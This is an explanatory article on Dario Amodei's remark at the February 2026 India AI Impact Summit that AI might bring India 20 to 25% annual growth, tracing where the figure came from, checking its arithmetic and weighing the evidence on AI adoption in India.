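# Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could bring India 20 to 25% annual economic growth

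## What Amodei said in New Delhi on 19 February 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 19 February 2026, on stage in New Delhi, he wondered aloud whether AI could give India annual economic growth of 20 or 25%. India's economy has recently grown by around 7% a year, which is already fast for a large country. Several outlets reported the remark as a forecast or something close to one.

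Amodei spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's closing declaration. The declaration is nonbinding, and Fortune (2026) judged that the week produced more investment than commitments.

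Amodei gave a short keynote at ten that morning and returned about an hour later for a fifteen-minute conversation with Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of the Indian technology company Infosys. Nilekani is also the architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, moderated. Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru that week and had just announced a partnership with Infosys, so Amodei was discussing India's prospects with the chairman of a new business partner. He could be expected to speak somewhat generously in that setting, but that doesn't make his growth figure wrong.

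### The answer

Matthan had reminded Amodei of "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's 2024 essay on how well things could go with very advanced AI, and asked what its "utopic vision" would be if he rewrote it for India. The full reply is in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

Amodei began with health. He said much of the essay applied everywhere, but a country as populous as India offers a "large possibility of experiments", many people in whom to study disease, and good medical researchers to do it. He would therefore "double down" on the passages about cures. He said that work with AI by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had basically solved the problem of working out the shapes of proteins, and that medicine needed some fifty advances of that kind.

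He then turned to the economy. He said India has so much technical skill that it "almost seems like a perfect case study" for the idea that AI could speed up growth, because the "base ingredients" are more or less present and AI could tie them together. He next said he had wondered about "10% growth rates, which sounds absurd" in rich countries, and attributed the thought to the positive scenario of his essay.

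Amodei gave three reasons India's growth could exceed that figure: India has a lot of catch-up growth still to do, it has great technical ability, and its people are eager to adopt AI. This made it "one of the few places in the world where I wonder", he said, "could there be 20 or 25 percent growth". He immediately added that this "sounds absurd, is unknown anywhere in the world". But he said that the more he thought about it, the more the factors seemed to add up to "a very bullish picture of how that growth could happen". He ended by saying he could imagine India becoming the large country that most embodies the idea.

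Amodei posed the figure as a question, using the verb "wonder". He did not say when such growth might begin, how likely it was, or how many years it might last. He gave three grounds for expecting faster growth in India, but no calculation to show how 10% in the rich world would become 20 or 25% there. Because he tied the 10% to his essay's positive scenario, the Indian figure presumably depends on the same scenario, in which AI becomes far more capable than it was in February 2026 and the world handles it well.

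After calling the number absurd, Amodei spent his remaining sentences arguing for it, so the remark was more than idle musing. A fair paraphrase is that he regarded 20 or 25% growth as a possibility worth taking seriously if things go very well. That claim is weaker than a forecast and harder to disprove, since a decade of 8% growth would not contradict it.

Nilekani, who spoke next, said he would be happy with 10% annual growth. Earlier in the session, when asked about risks, Amodei had said that AI could remove "a bunch of problems" that hold back catch-up growth in the Global South, and that growth there "can be very, very fast". But in his first answer, he had said that AI's economic effect could be much greater than it is even if the technology stopped improving, because companies take time to adopt new tools. He thought this was "even more so in the developing world". Amodei was therefore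 hopeful about Indian growth while holding that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else, is slow in countries like India. He did not explain how the two views fit together.

### How good the record is

The Digital Watch transcript was plainly produced by speech-recognition software. It renders the essay's title as "machines of love and grief" and Infosys as "FOSIS", and it has Nilekani saying that India's payment system, UPI, has 500 billion users. Quotations from it may therefore contain an occasional wrong word.

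The growth figures in the transcript are reliable, however. Matthan repeated them in his next question, when he asked how governments might unlock "this 20, 25% growth that Dario dreams of", and Nilekani mentioned the 25 in his answer. Press quotations also match. Telangana Today's *AI benefits for Global South and India can be huge* (2026) is a report from the Press Trust of India (PTI), the country's main news agency. Its version of the key sentence includes "I wonder", "20 or 25 percent" and "sounds absurd". PTI tidies the speech elsewhere, giving "technical adaptability" where the transcript has "technical adeptness".

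A third version of that phrase, "technical adaptiveness", appears in both Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) and The Pioneer's *Benefits of AI to be bigger for global south, India* (2026). These two articles are almost identical and follow the PTI story closely, but keep more of Amodei's hesitations. All three probably come from one wire report, so they count as one source for the wording.

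Business Today (2026) seems to have transcribed the session itself, judging by its mistakes. It prints "ketchup growth" for "catch-up growth", and a 10% growth "range" where Digital Watch has "rates". It agrees with the others on the figure for India, including the "I wonder". So at least two separate transcriptions of the session have the same numbers and the same hedge.

### The "test lab"

Business Today also wrote that Amodei called India the ultimate "test lab" for what AI can do for a country's economy, but it quoted only those two words. The phrase does not appear in the fireside transcript, in the earlier speech reproduced in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), or in his long interview with the investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath in Bengaluru on the same trip, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

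The closest thing to it comes from 16 February, three days before the session, when Amodei spoke to developers at an Anthropic event in Bengaluru. He said India's scale "allows us to do experiments here with hundreds of millions of people", so that builders learn faster than they could in a smaller market. Deccan Chronicle's *Technical Intensity Of India Unique* includes the quotation, and The Week's *Entrepreneurial energy and technical acumen is unique in India* (2026) paraphrases the same point.

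Other journalists used similar terms. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) put "testbed" in a heading. Outlook Business' *India Is a Critical Testing Ground for AI, Says Anthropic CEO* quoted Amodei as calling such an environment "ideal for testing and improving frontier AI systems", but those words are in neither summit transcript. He may have said them, or "test lab", in another conversation that week. "Test lab" is most likely a reporter's summary of several remarks about scale and experiment, so it is unsafe to quote as Amodei's.

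A "perfect case study" for an idea about growth is a country whose experience would show the idea to be true, while a "test lab" is a place where outsiders try things out. The distinction matters because an Indian reader could reasonably object to India being called a test lab, but few would object to "case study". When Amodei spoke of experiments on the summit stage, he was talking about medical research.

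### From a question to a prediction

News reports kept Amodei's hedging to different degrees. Business Today quoted his "I wonder" but introduced the remark as "a very ambitious prediction". PTI kept the hedge for India but dropped it for the rich world, stating flatly that AI use "could lead to" 10% growth there, which Amodei had offered only as a thought. Voice&Data (2026) reported that Amodei "suggested that AI could help India achieve annual growth rates of 20–25%", omitting both "I wonder" and his admission that the figure sounds absurd.

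Punam Singh (2026) was more careful, writing in *Nilekani and Amodei on building India as the use case capital* that Amodei "wondered if" AI could take India to 20 or 25% growth. But the heading above the passage, "The 25% growth dream", used Matthan's word "dream" and omitted the lower figure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge* kept a different part of the hedge, describing growth of "perhaps even 20–25% in a bullish scenario".

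None of these shorter versions grossly distorts what Amodei said, and the full quotation was available that day. But a reader who saw only them would have thought that the head of a leading AI company had made a forecast for India. The figure was also less central to his visit than the headlines implied. In his keynote an hour earlier, Amodei said that AI would "greatly grow the economic pie, including in India", but he gave no growth rate there or in the Kamath interview.

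Four days after the session, Business Today's *Nilekani Reveals AI Diffusion Plan For India's Farmers & Economy* (2026) said that Amodei "envisions 20-25% economic growth", without specifying that the growth was annual. On its own, that could mean an economy that ends up 20 to 25% larger than it would otherwise have been. Amodei didn't say "a year" in that sentence either, but he had just spoken of "growth rates" of 10% for rich countries, and the comparison only works if both figures are annual.

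### What a growth rate of 25% means

Those two readings imply very different growth rates. An economy that grows by 7% a year becomes a quarter larger in a little over three years without any help from AI. If AI gave India a single gain of 25%, spread over a decade, it would raise annual growth from 7% to roughly 9.4%. Growth of 25% every year for a decade would make the economy more than nine times its starting size.

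Economists measure growth by gross domestic product, or GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Nominal growth is the rise in that value at current prices, and real growth is what remains after removing inflation. The two are linked by a simple product:

(1 + nominal growth) = (1 + real growth) × (1 + inflation)

Amodei did not say whether he meant real or nominal growth. With inflation at 4%, real growth of 7% is nominal growth of about 11.3%. If he meant nominal growth, his 20 to 25% would be real growth of about 15 to 20% at the same inflation rate. He much more likely meant real growth, because countries with high inflation often record nominal growth above 25%, and nobody would call that absurd or unknown. From here on, "growth" without a qualifier means real growth.

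Amodei's first ground was catch-up growth, the fast growth a poorer country can achieve by adopting machines and methods that richer countries have already developed. A frontier economy, one that already uses the best available technology, has to wait for new inventions and usually grows more slowly. Amodei therefore gave a figure of 10% for frontier countries, where AI would have to speed up invention itself, and 20 to 25% for India, which could in principle have both that growth and catch-up growth.

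The usual way to get a feel for a growth rate is to ask how long it takes to double an economy. An economy that grows at a rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where g is a decimal, so that 7% is 0.07.

| Real growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
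| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Amodei's "20 or 25" percent, which sounds like a loose estimate, covers a wide range of outcomes once growth compounds. After ten years, an economy growing at 25% a year would be about 50% larger than one growing at 20% from the same starting size.

How long the growth lasts matters even more. One year at 25% instead of 7% would leave India about 17% richer. A country can grow that fast for a year just by recovering from a disaster, since an economy that has shrunk by a fifth needs exactly 25% growth to return to its earlier size. Ten consecutive years at 25% would leave India with nearly five times the output that 7% growth would have produced. Amodei's words could describe a single year or a sustained run, but only a sustained run resembles the transformation Matthan had asked him to imagine.

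## The origin of the figure, October 2024 to February 2026

In October 2024, sixteen months before he spoke in New Delhi, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay Matthan asked him to rewrite for India. Its third section gives a 20% growth rate as a goal for poor countries in general and doesn't mention India.

In the essay, Amodei assumed that "powerful AI" would arrive reasonably soon. By this he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and can run as millions of copies at once. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he asked what could happen in the five to ten years afterward if everything went right. He called his answers guesses and himself "an informed amateur"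 in development economics.

Amodei used an idea from economics to reason about how AI could speed up growth. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are little use once it has run out of planes. In the same way, he argued, extra intelligence speeds up a task only until something else runs short, such as data, time for experiments, or people's willingness to change their habits. He thought more intelligence could help biology a great deal, but he was less confident about economic growth, because economies are complex and depend so much on what people will accept.

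### How the 20% was put together

Amodei's precedent was East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for long stretches of the late twentieth century. He credited their planners with pulling "a few key levers", such as building export industries, rather than running whole economies. Choosing the right levers takes intelligence, so he thought it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed that rate.

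Amodei also expected growth from technology that spreads without anyone planning it. Mobile phones reached sub-Saharan Africa through markets, with no need for charity, and he thought better energy technology, building materials and transport drones might do the same. Cures would help too, since people without malaria or parasitic worms can produce more. His "dream scenario" was 20% annual growth in the developing world, with 10 percentage points from better economic decisions and 10 from the spread of technologies that AI had accelerated.

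Only the first 10% has a precedent, in East Asia, but that was the total growth rate of those economies and already included growth from a great deal of foreign technology. A poor country that used AI advice to repeat that record would also grow partly by importing machines and methods, so adding a second 10% for the spread of technology may count some of the same growth twice. Amodei could reasonably answer that he meant new technology, which the East Asian planners could not have imported. But the second 10% would then be a guess about inventions that did not yet exist.

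The first 10% has a different weakness, which is that it depends on governments taking an AI's advice. Earlier in the same section, Amodei wrote that he didn't think governments would, or should, turn their economic policy over to an AI. He also doubted that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the old objection that no central planner can gather all the knowledge that buyers and sellers express through prices. His AI finance minister must therefore be closer to an adviser. Amodei asked how anyone could get governments in poor countries to adopt such systems while respecting their right to decide for themselves, and he left the question open.

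He also wrote that poverty and corruption worsen each other, and that any AI plan for development would have to reckon with corruption and weak institutions. He worried that automation could make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to develop, and left that problem to economists and policymakers. Even in health, where he was most optimistic, he guessed that perhaps half of AI's benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

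Amodei's essay described the best case for the world, and the 20% was its most favorable outcome for poor countries. He called it "a dream scenario, not what happens by default", and ended the section "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could bring unprecedented growth rates.

### Checking the essay's arithmetic

Amodei said 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years, and would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level. He put income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States.

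Growth of 20% a year multiplies an income by about 2.5 over five years and by about 6.2 over ten. India's income per person, which Amodei did not give, was roughly $2,700 at the time.

| Starting income per head | After 5 years at 20% | After 10 years at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (sub-Saharan Africa) | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| $2,700 (India) | $6,700 | $16,700 |
| $12,100 | $30,100 | $75,000 |

Amodei's claim about sub-Saharan Africa is roughly right for ten years, the slow end of his range. China's income per head was about $13,000, and ten years of 20% growth would bring the region nearly to that level. After five years at that rate, it would be at less than half of China's level. To reach China's level in five years, it would have to grow by about 45% a year.

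The claim about American income is weaker, because a country growing 20% a year can pass $75,000 per person within ten years only if it starts at about $12,100 or more. China and Mexico were already above that level, but most poor countries, including India, were far below it. After ten years of 20% growth, India would have passed China's 2024 income but would still have less than a quarter of America's. It would need about 18 years to reach $75,000 at 20%, or 15 years at 25%.

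These calculations also ignore population growth. Amodei's 20% is growth in total GDP, and GDP per head grows more slowly when the population is growing. The population of sub-Saharan Africa grows by about 2.5% a year, so GDP growth of 20% there means growth of about 17% per head, and the ten-year figure falls from $12,400 to about $9,700. The correction for India is much smaller because its population grows by less than 1% a year.

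Amodei's figure of $2,000 for sub-Saharan Africa is at market exchange rates, so his comparison has to be judged at those rates. On that basis, his arithmetic is roughly right for Africa over a full decade but too optimistic for most of the countries he expected to overtake America. Economists often use purchasing power parity instead, which values output at a common set of prices because many goods and services cost less in poor countries. By that measure, India's income per head is around $11,000, and ten years of 20% growth would bring it fairly close to the American level.

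### From poor countries to "the economy"

Over the next year or so, Amodei's growth figures were no longer tied specifically to poor countries. In August 2025 John Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him for a podcast. In an extract in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), Collison says Amodei had talked about AI's potential to bring 10% annual growth. Collison didn't say which countries he had in mind. Amodei didn't dispute the number and spoke instead about relatives who had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

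He had already told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). He later used the same range for growth, so the two are easy to mix up.

In an interview with the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said there could be GDP growth of 5 to 10% along with 10% unemployment, a combination he called "the signature of this technology". His point was that AI might bring fast growth without the jobs that usually come with it. The quotation is in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*, and Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* has the same growth range in an extract from a report of the interview.

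At Davos he also described a "nightmare" in which, as PYMNTS reported it, some 10 million Americans, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, might see growth of as much as 50% while the rest of the country fell behind. A national growth rate could hide this. Suppose the fast-growing group produced 5% of American output and grew by 50% a year, while nobody else grew at all. National growth would be 2.5% in the first year but about 14% in the sixth, because by then the group would make up more than a quarter of the economy. A country could therefore report growth in Amodei's range while most of its people were no better off.

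Six days after Davos, Amodei gave a higher range in his second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to the first, is mostly about the dangers of AI. In its section on the economy, he wrote that advances in science, manufacturing and finance were "almost guaranteed" to make growth much faster. He said that in the earlier essay he had suggested "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible".

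That loosely summarizes what he wrote in 2024. In the first essay, 10% was both East Asia's past growth rate and the growth from each half of the dream scenario, while 20% was the total for the developing world. The section on development gives no growth rate for rich countries. In the new version, he presented the two numbers as a single range without tying it to any countries, and wrote that such growth "may be possible" rather than calling it a "dream".

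The new essay was gloomier about who would benefit. Amodei repeated his warning about entry-level jobs and thought that slow adoption would "merely buy us time". He feared that the world's wealth might increasingly collect in Silicon Valley, whose economy would run at a different speed from everywhere else. He again used the 10 to 20% range when imagining an economy in which single individuals own appreciable fractions of GDP. His jobs forecast runs to about 2030, so it can't be settled yet, but Fortune reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in American unemployment from AI.

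### The week before New Delhi

Amodei gave two long interviews in February before he flew to India. According to *Anthropic's CEO* (2026), a summary of his conversation with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he talked about AI raising global growth to unprecedented levels. The other interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, came out on 13 February and includes more numbers.

In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the industry's computing power was tripling every year and that the economy could not keep pace. "I think we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy", he said, but not 300%. He again credited the range, which would astonish most economists, to "Machines of Loving Grace". Here he used it as an upper limit on how fast computing could keep growing. He reasoned that if computing came to make up most of what the economy produces,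 it could grow no faster than the economy itself.

A little later he extended the fear he had voiced at Davos from one country to the world. He told Patel that growth might be 50% in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, and "not that much faster than its current pace elsewhere". He called this "a pretty messed up world" and said he thought a lot about how to prevent it.

In the same interview, Amodei said he worried less about rich countries, where markets work well enough to deliver new drugs, than about the developing world, where people might get left behind. He said Anthropic was working with groups that deliver medicine to sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America, because he didn't think this would "happen on its own". He did not present India as a candidate for record growth. Patel also asked whether catch-up growth could continue once labour is no longer scarce, an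 objection that applies directly to India.

In the interview, Amodei also gave a rough timetable, which his New Delhi remark lacks. He was about 90% confident that his country of geniuses would exist within ten years, and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. In the first essay, the five to ten years of the dream scenario begin when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2027, they would end between 2032 and 2037.

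### What changed on 19 February

| Date | Occasion | Growth per year | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | First essay | 20% | Developing countries, as a dream scenario |
| August 2025 | Collison interview | 10% (Collison's wording) | Not specified |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos | 5–10% | Not specified, with 10% unemployment |
| 26 January 2026 | Second essay | 10–20% | Not specified |
| 13 February 2026 | Patel interview | 10–20% | "The economy" |
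| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi | 10% | Rich countries |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi | 20–25% | India |

Amodei's range at Davos was lower than any growth rate in his first essay, perhaps because he was thinking of the United States or of the next few years, though he didn't explain the difference. In New Delhi he again treated rich and poor countries separately, as he had in 2024, but this time he gave a figure for rich countries too.

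Amodei had turned a goal for the developing world as a whole into a possibility for India, and had raised its upper end from 20 to 25%. No published calculation has turned up that explains the extra five points. Ten years of growth at 25% would take India's income per head to about $25,100, compared with $16,700 at 20%, again ignoring population growth.

Amodei may have reached the figure by starting from the dream scenario's 20% and adding a few points because India has more engineers and more enthusiasm for AI than most poor countries. Or he may have started from 10% in the rich world and added catch-up growth. The second guess fits the order in which he spoke, but catch-up growth would have to supply another 10 to 15 points, and East Asia's fastest-growing economies managed only about 10% in total.

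Amodei's reasons had also changed. In 2024, half of the 20% depended on governments making better economic decisions with AI's help. In the Digital Watch transcript, his answer about India doesn't mention AI finance ministers, corruption, weak institutions or the danger of automation for countries that have yet to industrialise. The three reasons he gave were now all features of India itself. He still called such growth rates absurd, but someone who heard only the New Delhi version would not have known that he had earlier listed several reasons why 20% growth might never happen.

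## The reasons given for India: technical skill, eagerness and early use of AI

Amodei put no numbers on India's technical ability, its eagerness to adopt AI or its room for catch-up growth. But according to Digital Watch's transcript, he had said earlier in the session that programming and mathematics make up a "substantially higher" fraction of Claude use in India than in most other places, and that the use of Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had doubled in India in four months. Outsiders can check both claims, at least partly, because Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a regular study of how people in different countries use Claude.

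Anthropic makes money from the enthusiasm Amodei was describing. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, after the United States. When Anthropic announced the opening of its Bengaluru office on 16 February, it named Air India, the payments company Razorpay and the IT firm Cognizant among its customers, and the Infosys partnership followed within days. Amodei anticipated the objection, telling the audience "I don't say that to promote Claude and Claude Code" and adding that he was sure the same was true of others, apparently meaning rival products. He may well have been sincere, but he was still describing his company's customers. Anthropic also produces the Economic Index, though several of the index's findings weaken Amodei's case for India.

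### Technical ability

Anthropic's usage data support the claim about programming. Its *India Country Brief* (2026) analysed about a million Claude.ai conversations from one week of November 2025, some 58,000 of them from India. Software-related tasks made up 45.2% of Indian use, the highest share of any country, ahead of Vietnam at 42.1% and Egypt at 39.2%. Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, made a similar comparison in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude’s No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*, giving figures of about 50% for India and 30% worldwide.

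But a high share of programming is weak evidence of skill. Vietnam and Egypt have higher shares than the United States, and few people would rank them above it in software. A likelier explanation, given in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), is that coding makes up a larger share of use in countries where people use Claude little. Where use is high, people also turn to it for education, science and business. Programmers seem to adopt Claude first, and their share stays large until other people follow.

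According to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026), the average working-age Indian used Claude 0.28 times as much as the world average in February 2026, and programming made up 1.6 times its usual share of that use. Multiplying the two figures gives India's use of Claude for programming as roughly 0.45 times the world average per working-age person.

India's position as the world's largest exporter of IT services is better evidence of its technical ability. So is its place in a ranking of AI competitiveness by Stanford University's AI institute, which Nolan (2026), in *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*, reported as third, behind the United States and China. India's size probably helps its ranking, but size is a real advantage for some purposes. A country needs only a limited number of good engineers to build a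 payment system that everyone can use, and India has already built one.

The November data also suggest that Indians give Claude harder work. Anthropic estimated from the conversations that the average task would have taken an Indian user 3.8 hours without AI and took 14.8 minutes with it, a 15-fold speedup compared with 12-fold worldwide. It did not time anyone at work. A speedup raises national output only in proportion to the share of work it affects. If AI made 2% of a country's work 15 times faster, it would save about 1.9% of the country's working time.

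Indian users also brought Claude a larger share of tasks that they could not have done alone. Anthropic estimated that a person could have done 84.6% of their tasks unaided, compared with 87.9% of tasks worldwide. This fits Amodei's idea that AI could supply what a poorer country lacks. Indian users also left more decisions to Claude, scoring 3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with a world average of 3.38. Anthropic took this as a sign that they trusted the model and that this trust was serving them well. But its 2025 report found that users in low-adoption countries generally hand over whole tasks more often, and people who delegate more may be checking the work less.

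### Eagerness

Amodei's claim that use had doubled is harder to confirm. Anthropic said in its Bengaluru announcement that its run-rate revenue in India (recent income scaled up to a full year) had doubled since October 2025. Amodei claimed the same increase over the same four months, so he may have been describing revenue as use. He may also have had separate figures, since Outlook Business reported him as saying that both use and revenue had expanded sharply. Revenue can double when a few large companies sign contracts, without many more Indians using AI.

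The Economic Index cannot settle this, because it gives each country's share of Claude use and not the total. But it does show whether India was pulling ahead of other countries. Anthropic measures use per head with a simple ratio:

usage index = share of world Claude.ai use ÷ share of world working-age population

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude exactly as much as its population would suggest.

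| Data | India's share of use | Usage index | Rank per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | 7.2% | 0.27 | not given |
| November 2025 | 5.8% | about 0.22 (calculated) | 101st of 116 |
| February 2026 | not given | 0.28 | 98th of 116 |

The calculated figure assumes that Anthropic counted population the same way throughout. The September numbers imply that India had about 27% of the working-age people in the comparison. India has a little under a fifth of the world's working-age people, so Anthropic presumably leaves out countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China.

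India's share of Claude use was almost the same at the end of the period as at the start. If India's use did double, use in the rest of the world must have grown at a similar pace, and the doubling reflects Claude's popularity more than anything special about India. The rise in India's share between November and February fits Amodei's account better, but the November figure comes from a single week.

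India is second in total use but near the bottom per person because it has so many people. In the September report, the United States had 21.6% of all use, three times India's share, with less than a quarter as many people of working age. The average American therefore used Claude about 13 times as much as the average Indian. Singapore's index was 4.6, Indonesia's 0.36 and Nigeria's 0.2. India's rank of about 100th out of 116 looks worse than it is, because Anthropic ranked only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample, which left out many that hardly use Claude.

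Low use doesn't prove a lack of enthusiasm, since people in poorer countries have less money to spend on AI and fewer office jobs in which to use it. Anthropic found that use of Claude per head rises strongly with income, and that India's was about what its income would predict. This is a difficulty for Amodei's argument, because if Indians were unusually eager to adopt AI, they should be using Claude more than other people with similar incomes.

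Claude use is a narrow measure of AI use, though, because Claude appeals so much to programmers. Nolan also reported a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, again second only to the United States. That is roughly a tenth of India's working-age population, and far too many people to be mostly software engineers. The figure is probably the best evidence for Amodei's second reason, although it comes from another company selling AI in India.

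Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers a wider range of products. It estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points since the first half of 2025. The relative gap barely changed, because the share of users grew by about 20% in the North and 18% in the South. The report also lists the fifteen economies where the share had grown fastest since June 2025. Twelve are in Asia, including Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. India is not on the list, where the smallest increase is 24.6%.

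These estimates are less reliable for India than for richer countries. The Star reported in *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) that they are based mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft turns this data into a national figure by adjusting first for how many people have a desktop computer, then for how much a country uses phones relative to desktops. Most Indians go online by phone, so India's figure depends heavily on the second adjustment.

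Still, other evidence also points to a wide gap in AI adoption. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* put adoption in middle-income countries, which include India, at a quarter of the level in high-income ones.

Adoption is also uneven within India. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi have about a fifth of the country's people but accounted for 52% of its Claude use in November. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found a similar pattern across occupations in poorer countries. It used five rounds of the Economic Index to measure how far the value of AI use is concentrated in a few occupations. High-income countries averaged 0.4 to 0.5 on this measure. Developing countries scored close to 1, which means that virtually all the value arose in a small group of professionals.

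Fan and Nguyen also valued the time that AI was already saving at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, a figure they call indicative. Even if the time saved in India had been worth the same share of its GDP, the country would have gained the equivalent of about half a year's normal growth, and only once.

### Beyond software

Language is one barrier. Fan and Nguyen found that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. English is an official language in India, but most Indians don't speak it. Amodei told the summit that many farmers speak one of the less common regional languages, and that a model that handles only the common ones will not reach them.

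Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort six months earlier to collect better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Matthan said that Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that week, was apparently doing very well in them. Amodei called it an improvement but said "we're not all the way there yet", since the aim was for Claude to be as good in the rarer languages as in English.

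In its announcement, Anthropic reported improvement but gave no scores. Independent checks are also limited. MMMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge in 14 languages, includes Hindi and Bengali but none of the other eight. Anthropic said it was working with two outside organisations, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, on tests of practical tasks in fields such as farming and law, and that it planned to publish them.

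Some evidence suggests that AI models attract more users when they improve in local languages. Microsoft reported that AI adoption in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japan saw a similar surge as models improved in Japanese. But nearly everyone in those countries already had internet access and basic digital skills. Microsoft put internet access across the Global South at 65.7%, so models that worked better in Tamil or Marathi would remove only one of several obstacles.

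Farming, which according to Anthropic employs nearly half of India's workers, is still at an early stage of using AI. Amodei said his company was trying to combine Claude with "Open Agri", a project that gives farmers information and advice. He was referring to OpenAgriNet, on which Anthropic works with the EkStep Foundation, a nonprofit Nilekani co-founded. Amodei said the work had started and that he wanted to expand it "a great deal". Anthropic announced only that it was "working towards deployments", so there was not yet evidence from the project of what Claude does for farmers.

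Nilekani gave a more advanced example. He said his team had worked with the state of Maharashtra on a farm-advice system called MahaVISTAAR, and had needed nine months to make it work safely at scale. A version for Ethiopia, built on the same lessons, took three months, and one for livestock, with the Indian dairy cooperative Amul, took three weeks.

That is a thirteenfold reduction over three projects, which supports Nilekani's view that much of the work of spreading a technology only has to be done once. The later teams did not have to work out again how to make the advice safe or bring institutions on board. If other projects saw similar reductions, AI could spread through India much faster than earlier technologies did.

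But three projects are a small sample, and Nilekani, who picked them, was promoting the approach. The projects also differed in more than their order. Amul already deals with millions of dairy farmers, so it was probably an easier place to launch than a whole state. And the times he gave cover only setting up a service, not how many farmers used it, whether its advice was right, or whether anyone followed it.

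Nilekani's figures also leave out farmers' income, which is what matters for growth. Good advice, such as to sow a week later, can raise income only if the farmer trusts it and can afford any seed or fertiliser it calls for. The farmer must then sell the larger harvest, and prices may fall if the neighbours have had the same advice. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare farmers who had the service with similar farmers who did not, over at least one full season, so three weeks was too short to measure it.

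AI advice for farmers would have a limited effect on India's GDP even if it were very successful. Farming produces nearly a sixth of the country's output. If the advice doubled what every farm produced over ten years, with no change in prices, it would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. Amodei's figure is 13 to 18 points above India's usual 7%.

The day before the session, Nilekani and his partners had launched a plan to repeat the Maharashtra experience elsewhere, with a target of "100 diffusion pathways by 2030". A diffusion pathway is a kind of playbook for a particular use of AI, covering the software, the safeguards, the data and the institutions that have to cooperate. Nilekani named Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation, the United Nations Development Programme and Kenyan partners as members of the coalition. He said about 40 countries already run some version of India's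 digital public infrastructure, which gives some grounds for confidence in the plan. But the target counts playbooks, not their benefits, which could be large or very small.

Anthropic's other Indian projects were also at an early stage. Pratham, a large education nonprofit, was testing a Claude-based exam-practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026. India has 50 million pending court cases, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts, was launching a WhatsApp helpline to give people case updates in Indian languages. Anthropic reported the scale of both projects, but not whether students learned more or cases moved faster.

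The announcement did include measured results from a software team at CRED, an Indian financial technology company, which delivered new features twice as fast with Claude Code and improved its test coverage by 10%. These gains are substantial if they last, but Anthropic did not say what they were measured against, and they came from the part of the economy that had already taken up AI.

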